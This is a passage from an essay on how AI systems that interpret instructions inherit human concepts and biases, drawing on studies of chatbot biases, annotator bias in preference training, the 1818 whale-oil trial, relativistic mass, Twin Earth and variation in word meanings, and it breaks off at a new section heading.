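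"Amplified" therefore only partly fits. People do have an omission bias, but the participants did not show one on the questions about helping, and the models' tendency to answer "no" has no clear human counterpart. To find where the biases came from, a fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed the two biases strongly. Maier told Dolan that they came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. The comparison does not separate the stages of chatbot training, so it can't show whether the written examples or the human ratings caused the biases. Either way, this was a learned prior, since nobody had specified a preference for inaction.

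Centaur is closer to an explicit prior, because its makers chose human decisions as the training target. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) assembled about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments and wrote them out as text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice, training only added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. For people who were not in its training data, Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64% to the choices they made, compared with 56% for the original Llama. It also predicted choices better than psychologists' specialised models in all but one experiment.

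This training rewards a model for predicting a foolish choice as much as a wise one, and the model acquired at least one human limitation. In four economic games, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%, although the two sets of responses had matching statistics. The people in the original experiment had shown the same pattern. This was a success for Binz and colleagues, who wanted a model of human behaviour. An interpreter with the same weakness would be worse at following an instruction such as "negotiate a delivery date with the supplier's software".

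Participants in the fourth study showed little of either bias on most of the tests, so Centaur's lack of both biases makes sense if a faithful copy is about as biased as the people it copies. Imitating people's choices can therefore have different results from training on their approval, but this was one comparison within one family of models.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) seems to point the other way. It found that models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The study fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both its own and the other's instruction data, with three random seeds per combination, and scored the results on 32 cognitive biases. Thirty of these came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and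 colleagues, 2024), whose tests compare a neutral question with one that contains a nudge, such as asking how much of a budget to allocate after first asking whether it should be more than 74%. The silhouette score, which measures how tightly the members of a group cluster and has a maximum of 1, was 0.104 for grouping by pretraining and 0.028 for grouping by instruction data. Both are low, but only the first was statistically significant.

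These results are compatible with those of Cheung and colleagues. Itzhak and colleagues compared overall patterns of bias, whereas Cheung and colleagues compared the size of two biases before and after chatbot training. Itzhak and colleagues also found that some biases were almost absent from the pretrained models and appeared only after fine-tuning. For example, one measure of belief bias (letting prior beliefs affect whether an argument seems valid), on a scale from −1 to 1, went from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 and from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. Pretraining may largely determine the direction of a bias, and later training its strength. All these measurements concern learned priors.

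The exact sizes of these biases deserve some caution. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that just relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgments. A habit of answering "no" may also have little to do with moral concepts, though the user still gets bad advice.

Some human biases may also be sensible. Dentella and colleagues argue that a model with fewer cognitive biases is not necessarily a better decision maker, and shortcuts often work well for people with limited time and attention. In one experiment that Binz and colleagues analysed, people chose between two products using four experts' ratings. A mixture of two shortcuts, counting the favourable ratings and following the most reliable expert, predicted their choices about as well as Centaur did.

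The second shortcut, reading only the best expert's rating, can work surprisingly well. Suppose four experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, independently of one another. The first favours product A, the second rates the products equally, and the last two favour product B. The first rating is evidence of 9 to 1 for A, while the last two ratings together are evidence of only (7/3) × (6/4), or 3.5 to 1, for B. Someone who reads only the first rating therefore chooses correctly and saves most of the effort. If the second and third experts favour B instead, their combined evidence is 9.3 to 1, which slightly outweighs the first expert's, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

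Saving effort is a good reason for a person to use the shortcut, but a weaker one for an interpreter to copy it when choosing for the user, because the interpreter can read all four ratings with almost no effort. It still needs to know about the shortcut to understand a user who asks for "the one the experts liked" after reading a single review. In principle, it could predict that she will use the shortcut without using it for its own decisions.

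### Stereotypes

A stereotype is often a typicality judgment about people, so it can enter a similarity space in the same way as the low score for penguins. It does more harm there because the system may extend a judgment about one person to others. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, analyse a learner that predicts the value of a new action from its similarity to actions it already has ratings for. With a single rated example and suitable scaling, the prediction is

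$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = k(\text{new}, \text{old})\times y_{\text{old}}$$

where *k* is the similarity and *y* is the rating. Suppose a robot at the door of an office building admits a thief who talked his way past it, and its owner rates this −1 and says, "Don't let in anyone like that again." The next visitor has an appointment but shares the thief's accent. If similarity depends on behaviour, *k* might be 0.2 and the predicted value of admitting her −0.2. If the human judgments behind *k* treated people with that accent as alike, *k* might be 0.7 and the prediction −0.7, low enough for the robot to turn her away. The owner's words were about conduct, but the robot took "like that" from the raters.

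A concept bottleneck can have the same problem, hidden by the name of a concept. Suppose a company tells a system to "put the most professional photos on the staff page", and "professional" is on the system's list of concepts. The estimator for that concept was trained on photos labelled by people. If the labellers gave lower marks to women in headscarves, the estimator will too, but the list won't show this bias. A bottleneck does make the bias easier to test for, because an auditor can change one detail in a photo and see whether the estimate for "professional" changes.

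Wynn and colleagues, however, found that human-like representations help a system learn human values. They collected people's ratings of written descriptions of actions, along with similarity judgments from people and several language models. An agent received a fixed table of similarities and had to learn the ratings by trial and error. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of 10 actions drawn at random from a set of 50, received a noisy rating for its choice and updated its predictions. The researchers counted how often it chose a bad action, defined as one that people had rated below 50.

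Agents whose similarity judgments were more like humans' learned faster, took fewer harmful actions and generalised better to actions they had not tried. This held for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness. In the paper's example, a robot that has been told off for stealing candy should also avoid worse thefts without having to try them. The theory predicts that errors grow as the learner's similarity judgments diverge from the teacher's. It also predicts that a mismatch in how they compare new actions with familiar ones, where an interpreter most needs help, does more harm than an equal mismatch in how they compare familiar actions with each other.

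This is evidence about something close to an explicit prior, because the experimenters supplied the similarities and kept them fixed. It is good evidence against the view that human bias makes human concepts useless for learning values. But people also supplied the ratings that counted as correct. If the people who judged similarity and those who rated the actions shared a stereotype, an agent that absorbed it would score better. Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment helpful but not sufficient.

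### Why more annotators don't remove a shared bias

Designers might hope to remove bias by asking more people. A short calculation shows which biases this removes. Suppose annotator *k* compares two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and that people lean towards some feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as following the conventional reading of the request. A simple model of the annotator's choice is

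$$P(k \text{ prefers } y_1) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) + \theta_k[\delta(y_1) - \delta(y_2)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *r* is an answer's quality, δ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not, and θₖ is the strength of this annotator's leaning. We can write θₖ as θ̄ + εₖ, where θ̄ is the average leaning and the deviations εₖ sum to zero. Now add the average leaning to the quality score:

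$$\tilde{r}(y) = r(y) + \bar{\theta}\,\delta(y)$$

If we replace *r* with this new score and θₖ with εₖ, every probability stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether people lean towards conventional answers or those answers are better. More votes wouldn't help, just as more small sums wouldn't help us distinguish plus from quus.

The deviations depend on who is voting, but the model receives only the request and the answer. It can't represent one annotator's deviation as a property of the answer, so the deviations largely cancel. The shared leaning depends only on the answer, so it can become part of the reward. For example, three annotators with leanings of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would choose the conventional one of two equally good answers 62%, 73% and 82% of the time, or 72% on average. Three million annotators with the same spread of leanings would give the same average more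 precisely.

Training can then make the leaning stronger. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, the model has no separate reward score. Its reward is implicit in how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer. If training runs to its theoretical optimum, the final probabilities are

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\tilde{r}(y)/\beta}$$

where β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. A shared leaning multiplies the odds on the conventional answer by e raised to the power θ̄/β. With θ̄ = 1 and β = 1, even odds become 2.7 to 1, or 73%, the same as a typical annotator's preference. With β = 0.1, a common setting, they become about 22,000 to 1. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum. But if an interpreter did reach those odds, a user who meant the unusual reading would need more than 14 extra observations to overcome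 them, even if each favoured her reading by 2 to 1.

Other methods train separate reward models to predict people's preferences, and these models can also exaggerate annotators' habits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed one such feature of an answer at a time and compared the models' preferences with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, and the study traced the biases to patterns in the training data. Comparing the models with the majority could expose these errors, but it would not expose a bias that the majority shares.

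Comparing annotators who judged the same pairs shows which are more biased than others, but not how much bias they all share. High agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias, because sharing a bias makes people agree more. To detect one, designers need a standard that doesn't come from the annotators' votes. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) used pairs of images in which one was meant to match a written description better. To check that people saw the intended answer, the researchers had six annotators judge 900 pairs solely on the match with the text. Designers can also add training pairs that count against the favored feature, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did, or recruit annotators with the opposite bias. Using an outside standard or adding training pairs requires someone to have identified the bias beforehand, while recruiting requires finding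 annotators who don't share it.

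## Instructions built on mistaken categories

Some human categories are mistaken. People sometimes group together things that science separates, or use one word for two different quantities. This is different from rating a penguin a poor example of a bird, since people who do that still know it is one. An interpreter that copies human concepts faithfully will copy the mistaken categories too, and it then has to work out what an instruction covers when the instruction uses one. Courts have long faced the same problem. One of the clearest cases, from New York in 1818, concerned a law about fish oil.

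### The whale-oil trial

New York State law required inspectors to measure, examine and brand all fish oil on sale. As the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* recounts, they could charge anyone who failed to comply a penalty of $25 a barrel. Samuel Judd, an oil merchant, bought three barrels of whale oil that nobody had inspected. When James Maurice, an inspector, tried to collect the penalty, Judd answered that the law did not apply because whales are not fish.

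A jury in the Mayor's Court heard the case on the last two days of 1818. Judd's chief witness was Samuel Latham Mitchill, a well-known naturalist and former senator, who testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". Recent science supported him. *On Whales and Fish* (Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña, 2020) explains that naturalists classed whales with fish because of where they live, until 1758, when the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus began to classify them by anatomy.

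Maurice's lawyers did not dispute the anatomy. They argued that words in a law for the whole community should be read as the community uses them, and that most people called whales fish. They also cited scripture. Besides the zoology, Judd's lawyers had an argument based on the oil trade. According to Phillips's *Cetacean semantics*, oil merchants never sold whale oil as fish oil, and one of them testified that the two were as different as molasses and sugar.

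The judge, Richard Riker, told the jurors to clear Judd if they found either that whales are not fish or that whale oil is not fish oil. They took fifteen minutes to find for Maurice. Judd asked for a new trial, but before Riker ruled on the request, the legislature passed a law that limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker refused the request, reasoning that the legislators would not have needed to exclude whale oil unless the old law had covered it. Judd had to pay, and Maurice resigned because the job was no longer worth much.

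### Three readings of the law

If an AI system had carried out New York's inspections using a folk reading of the law, in which "fish" meant what most New Yorkers at the time meant by it, the system would have inspected whale oil. That would have matched the eventual verdict. People who have to obey a law also need to understand it without consulting an anatomist, which is a good reason to prefer the ordinary meaning.

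But the folk reading depends on which words the interpreter looks up. Whale oil is included if the interpreter works out what "fish" means and then adds "oil", but excluded if it treats "fish oil" as a single term of trade, because nobody in the trade used that term for whale oil. Phillips thinks the jurors went wrong here by overlooking the merchants whom the law was meant to regulate. A prior over single concepts, such as a list of named categories, would lead to the same mistake because it has no entry for "fish oil".

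A scientific reading would have spared Judd the penalty, but for a poor reason. Whether an animal has lungs is irrelevant to whether someone has adulterated its oil. The scientific reading has also become less clear since 1818. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña note that biologists no longer regard fish as a proper group. The smallest complete branch of the evolutionary tree that contains every fish also contains whales, cows and people. An interpreter that used only complete branches would therefore classify both whales and people as fish.

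The third option is to read the law by its purpose. Phillips reports that the legislature acted after fraud in the trade in what we would now call fish liver oil. If the purpose was to stop that fraud, the law doesn't cover whale oil. The Historical Society of the New York Courts describes the purpose more broadly, as protecting the public from contaminated oil, in which case the law probably does cover whale oil. Every inspection of a barrel of liver oil fits both purposes, just as every small sum fits both plus and quus. Reading by purpose therefore also requires a prior over purposes.

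The new law doesn't show which purpose the old one had. Riker took the change as evidence that the old law had covered whale oil, but a legislature might also pass a clearer law because a jury had misread the first one. The historian D. Graham Burnett, whom Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña quote, says oil merchants had lobbied for the change, so the legislators may also have changed their minds.

Purpose is still the best guide when the interpreter knows it. The philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill reached this view within a few decades of the trial. Mill held that whether whales are fish depends on why we are classifying them. Whewell thought that anatomists should not call whales fish but that anyone dealing with the whale fishery could. If someone argued that laws about fish did not apply to whales, he wrote, the plea "would be rejected at once by an intelligent judge". Whewell had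 a different purpose in mind from the one Phillips attributes to the New York legislature, so two people who both interpret a law by its purpose can still disagree about what it covers.

Suppose a host tells a kitchen robot to leave nuts out of dinner because a guest is allergic. A robot that used the botanical category could endanger the guest by serving peanuts, which are legumes, or almonds, which are the seeds of a fruit like a peach. The folk category would rule out both. If the robot also considered the purpose of the instruction, it would check the sauces for ground almonds and ask which nuts the guest reacts to.

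For some words, though, the folk reading is the dangerous one. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña give the example of "dead". Doctors used to pronounce people dead when they were in a deep faint or their hearts had briefly stopped, and families buried some of them. The doctors had applied the word properly by the standards of the time, but the patients were alive. Nobody who asks for the dead to be buried wants a living person buried because they meet those standards. By contrast, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893) that tomatoes counted as vegetables for import duty, even though it knew that botanists called them fruit. It followed everyday usage, and few people think it made a mistake.

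Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña call "dead" a strict term, because we accept only one correct use of it, and "fruit" a tolerant one, because we accept both the cook's use and the botanist's. An interpreter with human concepts would have to learn how strict each word is, as well as what it covers, and keep up with changes. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña argue that "fish" was tolerant in 1818 and has since become much stricter about whales, which is why the verdict now looks wrong even to people who know how New Yorkers talked then. They attribute the change partly to Linnaeus and partly to commerce and growing moral concern about whaling. A prior fixed in 1818 would have been out of date within a few generations.

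### Two quantities called mass

In the whale case, people at least knew what the candidates were. The word "mass" raises a harder problem, because before Albert Einstein published his theory of relativity in 1905, nobody knew that there was a choice to make. Relativity distinguishes a body's rest mass, *m*, which is the same at every speed, from its relativistic mass, *M*, which grows as the body moves faster:

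$$M = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Physicists before Einstein believed that a body's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true of rest mass but not of relativistic mass. They also believed that momentum equals mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass but not of rest mass, so neither quantity makes both beliefs true.

Their measurements could not distinguish between the two quantities either. The two differ by five parts in a billion at the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, about 30 kilometres a second, and by 25% at 60% of the speed of light.

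Suppose an engineer in 1850 wrote a standing order for a laboratory, "Stop the machine if the mass of any particle changes," and an interpreter now has to apply it to a particle accelerator. Speeding up an electron changes its relativistic mass but not its rest mass, so whether the machine has to stop depends on which one "mass" means. Reading everything the engineer wrote would not help, because his uses of the word fit both quantities equally well. Asking him would not have helped either, unless the interpreter had first taught him some relativity.

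Quus never posed this difficulty in practice, because people find it so unnatural that a human prior all but rules it out. But rest mass and relativistic mass are both legitimate physical quantities. Physicists before Einstein described mass both as an amount of matter and as resistance to a push. A prior taken only from speakers' words might favour rest mass given the first description and relativistic mass given the second.

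Philosophers disagree about what the older physicists meant by "mass". Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact about which of the two modern quantities they meant. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view as being that their word partially referred to both. *Meaning spaces* discusses Thomas Kuhn's argument that Newton's laws are not really a special case of Einstein's, because words such as "mass" change their reference from one theory to the other. If Kuhn is right, the engineer meant neither modern quantity.

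Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, describes a more optimistic view based on Lewis's idea of eligibility. We often prefer to say that people in the past were talking about something real and interesting and had some false beliefs about it. The alternative is to find some contrived quantity that makes their beliefs true. That rules out a patchwork that switches from one kind of mass to the other to suit each sentence. It is less help in choosing between the two real quantities. If rest mass is a basic term, relativistic mass needs the formula above. But if we start from energy, *E*, and momentum, *p*, relativistic mass is just *E*/*c*², and rest mass needs the longer definition:

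$$m = \frac{\sqrt{E^2 - p^2c^2}}{c^2}$$

Which quantity has the shorter definition therefore depends on the starting vocabulary, as with green and grue. Williams also asks why people's words should refer to a property they have never heard of just because it is fundamental.

Brown (2007) reports in *On the concept of mass in relativity* that over the previous fifteen years physicists had increasingly used "mass" for rest mass alone, influenced by journal articles and the habits of particle physicists. The argument continued, and Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* describes a dispute over how to translate one German word in a letter Einstein wrote on the subject. An interpreter trained on recent physics would probably take "mass" in the engineer's order to mean rest mass. But physicists changed their usage for clarity, which tells us little about what the engineer meant.

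The interpreter can at least find out when the ambiguity matters. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes judging the terms of a physical theory within the range of conditions where the theory is accurate. On this approach, the laboratory's interpreter would follow the order at everyday speeds, where both quantities give the same result, and ask whoever is now in charge before applying it to fast particles. The interpreter would need to know some physics to find the boundary between these cases, because the human prior does not supply it.

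The order in which people encounter new things sometimes determines what a word covers. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña describe a thought experiment about islanders whose word "ave" applies to birds, the only flying things they know. If the islanders first see an aeroplane in the air, they will call it an ave and conclude that some aves are not alive. If they first see one on the ground, they will say it is not an ave and conclude that things other than aves can fly. Either way, they would not think they had changed the word's meaning. An interpreter that had to apply a rule about aves to the first aeroplane would help decide whether the word covers aeroplanes, because even careful study of the islanders' earlier speech would not settle the question.

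### Do human concepts already defer to the facts?

Defenders of human concepts can reasonably reply that people know they can be wrong about what things are, and often intend their words to be interpreted according to the facts. Someone who asks for a gold ring wants gold, whether or not she can recognise it. This intention is called deference. If it is part of the human concept, a faithful copy will include it, and the interpreter will disregard the user's mistakes because she wants it to.

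The classic argument for deference comes from Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973). He imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about what they each called "water". Putnam argues that they still meant different things, because each meant whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around him. If a traveller had brought XYZ to Earth in 1750, people here would have mistakenly called it water.

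Putnam cannot tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two trees are identical, yet by "elm" he means elms. He can do this because he relies on other people who know the difference, an arrangement he calls the division of linguistic labour. A gardening robot that took its concepts only from Putnam's head could not follow his instruction to cut down the elm, but one that understood his reliance on experts would look up how to identify an elm. Putnam points out that some words, such as "chair", do not depend on experts in this way.

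For decades, most philosophers assumed that ordinary people would agree with Putnam about XYZ. Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested this in a series of experiments in *Water is and is not H2O*. In the first, they recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension questions. Each person read about a liquid, a metal or an animal that looked just like water, gold or a tiger but had a different inner structure. They then chose one of three statements: that it was water (or gold, or a tiger), that it was not, or that it was in one sense but was not in a deeper sense.

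| Looks the same, different structure | Both, in different senses | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Putnam's answer is in the last column, and it was not the most popular in any row. But when the substance or animal also looked different, 69% to 81% of people chose it. Appearance therefore mattered to people even though they knew the structure was wrong.

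A second group of 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed statement separately on a scale from 1 to 7. When the thing looked right, the claim that "there's a sense in which" it is a member averaged 4.73 and the claim that it is not truly one averaged 4.39, both slightly above the midpoint of 4.

Tobia and colleagues then varied the setting, telling some of 456 participants about a university rule that science students must receive water for a practical test, and others about a town rule against making pools of water without approval. People were more willing to count the Twin Earth liquid as water under the town's rule than the university's. More people also accepted genetically modified salmon that only a laboratory could tell from ordinary ones as salmon when the question was about selling fish at a farmers' market than when it was about laboratory testing. This held for both 150 people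 recruited online and 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale.

Tobia and colleagues conclude that people probably have two criteria for belonging to a natural kind, one based on appearance and use and the other on underlying structure. They admit that there are other possible explanations, such as that people choose the mixed statement because a case is borderline, much as they might say that a man of 5 feet 11 inches is tall in one sense and not in another. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, also argue that words for natural kinds have two readings and that the conversation determines which applies.

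A later experiment did not find this ambiguity. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) presented 600 people with similar discoveries, such as a liquid that resembled water but was not H₂O, and used three sets of questions to test whether they thought the new samples belonged to the kind. The results fitted the view that underlying structure is the only criterion for membership, which is close to what Putnam had assumed.

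Part of the conflict may come from how researchers ask their questions. A statement that begins "There's a sense in which" prompts people to look for a sense that makes it true. In pilot studies for *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann (2022) found that some people counted a statement as true if the speaker believed it. Others judged whether it would be true today, though the question was about an eighteenth-century speaker. Koch and Wiegmann therefore taught their participants these distinctions first, and more of them then agreed with Putnam than earlier studies had suggested. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, Devitt and Porter (2021) argue that researchers should study how people use such words instead of asking for their intuitions about reference. For an interpreter, usage seems the better evidence. We learn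 more about what a customer ordered from whether she returns a ring on learning that it isn't gold than from her answer to a question about Twin Earth.

The two findings call for different priors. If Tobia and colleagues are right, a faithful human prior contains two readings of "water", and the interpreter must use the setting to choose between them. Deference would then protect users only in some settings, since a town official who bans pools of water does not want an exception for XYZ. If the 2023 finding is right, a faithful prior has one reading, based on structure, and appearance is only evidence of structure. The interpreter would then need chemistry to know what the official banned, and it might have to tell her that her rule doesn't cover a pool of XYZ in which a child could drown. In that case, it would need to consider the rule's purpose as well as the meaning of its words.

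Even if people do defer, the usual methods of copying their concepts may leave the deference out. Similarity training on pictures can't capture it, because a glass of XYZ and a glass of water look the same in a picture. People's ratings also reflect everyday use much more than chemistry. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025), a study of Italian speakers, found that laypeople's ratings of how typical a kind of water was had a correlation of 0.87 with its importance in human life, and no relation to how much H₂O people thought it contained. For chemists, the correlation with importance was 0.80, and their estimates of H₂O content improved the prediction only slightly.

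A concept bottleneck that learns "gold" from labelled photographs learns what labellers call gold, which may not be gold. An interpreter that ranks candidate readings can do better if its designers include "whatever is the same substance as these samples" among the candidates. A language model may also learn from text to defer somewhat to what things actually are over what people call them, because people write about fake gold and mistaken diagnoses.

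Deference also requires facts that settle the question. Mitchill gave the jurors the best zoology available, and they still found for Maurice. This is weak evidence that they rejected deference, because Phillips thinks local political prejudice probably influenced them, and they may have accepted the zoology but thought it irrelevant. Deferring to the facts would not tell the engineer which of two quantities "mass" refers to. And if a user asks for a horoscope that will identify a good employee, no expert can say which people the stars favour, because the stars have no bearing on who is a good employee.

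Misuse can also change the facts about meaning that people defer to. Koch and Wiegmann ran two experiments, each with 200 English speakers, about people who settle on Twin Earth and keep calling the local liquid "water" or the local seasoning "salt". Participants tended to judge that after long use the words referred to the new substances, even though the settlers never meant to change their meaning. If they are right, an interpreter that misapplied a word for millions of users over many years might eventually change the word's meaning, so that its use became correct.

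### May a useful category ignore the world's structure?

The whale also became the standard example in a broader argument about whether a category can be mistaken. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds*, realists hold that such categories help us reason because they track real similarities and differences in the world. Antirealists deny this, so they need another explanation for why some classifications work so much better than others.

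W. V. O. Quine's essay *Natural Kinds* (1969) gives an influential account of this, starting from Goodman's puzzle about grue. We expect the next emerald to be green because we find green things similar, and people are born with some such sense of similarity. He suggested that this sense works as well as it does because creatures whose sense of similarity led them to false expectations tended to die before they could reproduce. But natural selection tuned it to finding food and avoiding danger, and it gives colour an importance that colour does not have in physics. Science therefore gradually replaces it with better groupings. One of Quine's examples was that whales and porpoises are no longer classed as fish.

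On this account, a human prior is a good starting point, but people revise it. A system that copied only the innate categories would have a child's categories without an adult's corrections. One that copied adult usage would get whatever mix of old and revised categories people had when its designers collected the data.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended leaving categories unrevised in *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014). He imagines telling King Solomon that he is wrong to class whales with fish. Solomon replies that his word covers animals of the sea, which one ministry manages with ships, while another manages land animals with horsemen. Moving whales to the second ministry because they have a few tiny hairs would be absurd. Solomon has made no error about whales, and the anatomist's category would be less useful to him. Alexander argues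 that the facts about each animal are fixed, but people choose where to draw lines between animals, and some choices are more useful than others. He also applies this to gender, arguing that classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with spares them suffering and contradicts no fact.

Zack M. Davis replied in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), a LessWrong essay about categories in general. He argues that we use categories to infer things we haven't observed from things we have. If we hear that an animal is a mammal, we expect warm blood and milk. How many such inferences a category supports depends on which features occur together in the world. Someone who redraws a category for reasons unrelated to those patterns will make worse predictions with it, and so will anyone who relies on their word.

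| | Salmon | Dolphin | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in water | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has fins | Yes | Yes | No |
| Breathes air | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is warm-blooded | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suckles its young | No | Yes | Yes |

Grouping dolphins with salmon helps someone predict where to find dolphins but misleads them about how dolphins breathe. Alexander and Davis could agree on every entry in this table, and also that a fisherman and a vet care about different rows. They disagree about whether people may also move a category's boundary for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as sparing others distress. Alexander thinks they may, while Davis thinks this reduces accuracy and that people overlook the loss when they describe the boundary as a free choice.

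The history of "fish" gives each of them some support. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña think that concern for whales helped make it unacceptable to call them fish, so values did affect the category. But they add that vegetarians could not get salmon removed from the category in the same way, because that would conflict too much with biology. Values seem to have most influence where the world's divisions leave some room for choice.

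An interpreter has to work out which things the user's category covers and predict what will happen to them. This dispute tends to confuse the two tasks. Solomon's categories are right for the first task. If he bans fishing in a bay and his word for fish includes dolphins, his officials should protect the dolphins. Davis's standard is better for the second task. An interpreter could kill dolphins if it inferred from Solomon calling them fish that they breathe water.

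People can keep a legal category separate from a scientific one. According to Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña, the New York jurors who decided that whales were fish under the law did not question that whales are mammals. Similarity training makes this separation harder for a machine because it gives the model a single set of distances. If the raters placed dolphins next to salmon, the model would be more likely to include dolphins in the fishing ban and to expect them to have gills. Designers could reduce this risk by using human categories to interpret the instruction and a separate, scientific model to predict the results.

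A robot can use a person's mistaken categories to work out what she means and a scientific model to predict what will happen. This works until an instruction depends on a false prediction. Suppose an aquarium manager who thinks dolphins are fish with gills tells a robot to keep all the fish under water while workers repair the roof. The robot can use her category to work out that she means the dolphins too, but the scientific model predicts that they will drown. The robot then has to tell her that she is wrong about dolphins.

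## Whose concepts the prior should contain

The aquarium robot had one manager, so it could use her word for fish. Most interpreters serve many people, and their designers have to decide whose concepts the prior will contain. The decision would hardly matter if, as people tend to assume, everyone had nearly the same concepts.

### Differences within one language

A US government survey asks people whether they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* (Duan and Lupyan, 2023) describes a study in which researchers asked respondents how they had understood the question. About half had counted only puffs they inhaled, and the other half had counted every puff. For 54%, a single puff was enough to count as smoking a cigarette, while 23% counted only cigarettes they had finished. The researchers studied 37 concepts this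 way, and only 51% of respondents shared the majority's reading.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for similar differences in what people mean by the names of common animals and well-known politicians. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each person one word, such as "finch". Each person then answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" and guessed how many people in 100 would give the same answer. Every question appeared twice, and people repeated their first answer 88% of the time, so they were not answering at random.

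The researchers sorted the people who had the same word into groups with similar answers. Their method does not fix the number of groups in advance. It starts with a prior that favours a few large groups. For *n* people in groups of sizes *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the setting they used gives

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_k)=\frac{(x_1-1)!\,(x_2-1)!\cdots(x_k-1)!}{n!}$$

Three people therefore have a prior probability of 1/3 of forming one group and 1/6 of forming three. The method then compares each grouping with the answers, assuming that two answers from the same group match 88% of the time. With only two people, one group and two groups start out equally probable. Each matching answer multiplies the odds of one group by about 1.8, and each mismatch divides them by about 4.1. The method therefore puts the two people together if they agree on at least 26 of the 36 questions, and separates them if they agree on fewer.

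Marti and colleagues treat each group as having its own variant of the concept. With up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 variants for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. To estimate how many variants their sample had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. In its basic form,

$$\hat S = S_{\text{seen}} + \frac{n-1}{n}\times\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

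where *f*₁ is the number of groups with one member and *f*₂ the number with two. If 90 people formed ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be 14. Many one-person groups suggest that a larger sample would turn up more. From a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 variants. Two people picked at random would share a variant 14% to 70% of the time for the animals and 13% to 33% of the time for the politicians.

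A second experiment used features instead of similarities. A thousand people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but disagreed about whether they are graceful. The number of variants was about the same as before, at 6 to 11 for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians.

It is easy to read too much into these numbers. People who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin would probably still pick out the same birds as finches. An interpreter can therefore ignore the disagreement when it has to find photos of finches, but not when it has to find "something like a finch". Marti and colleagues also say that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree on a typical question. They base this on a figure that averages 50% and falls to 33%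 for some words. It can't be a plain rate of agreement, because two people picked at random agree on a two-way question at least about half the time, however opinion divides. However, the researchers think they undercounted the variants, because they asked few questions and their participants were fairly alike.

Participants misjudged how many others agreed with them. On most questions, they expected about two-thirds of people to share their answer, whatever the true share. Even those whose answer almost nobody else gave usually thought they were in the majority. A user with an unusual concept therefore has no reason to explain it, so designers can't rely on her to tell the system that she means something different.

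People seem to do better at judging which concepts are widely shared. In *Shades of confusion*, Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) analysed data from 485 people who chose the colour they most associated with words such as "lemon" and "fairness", then rated how strongly others would share their choice. Across the words, these ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with actual agreement. So people can tell that others agree more about "lemon" than about "fairness", but they may still misjudge how much others agree about either word. Marti and colleagues found a weaker positive correlation of 0.45.

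### Differences between languages and cultures

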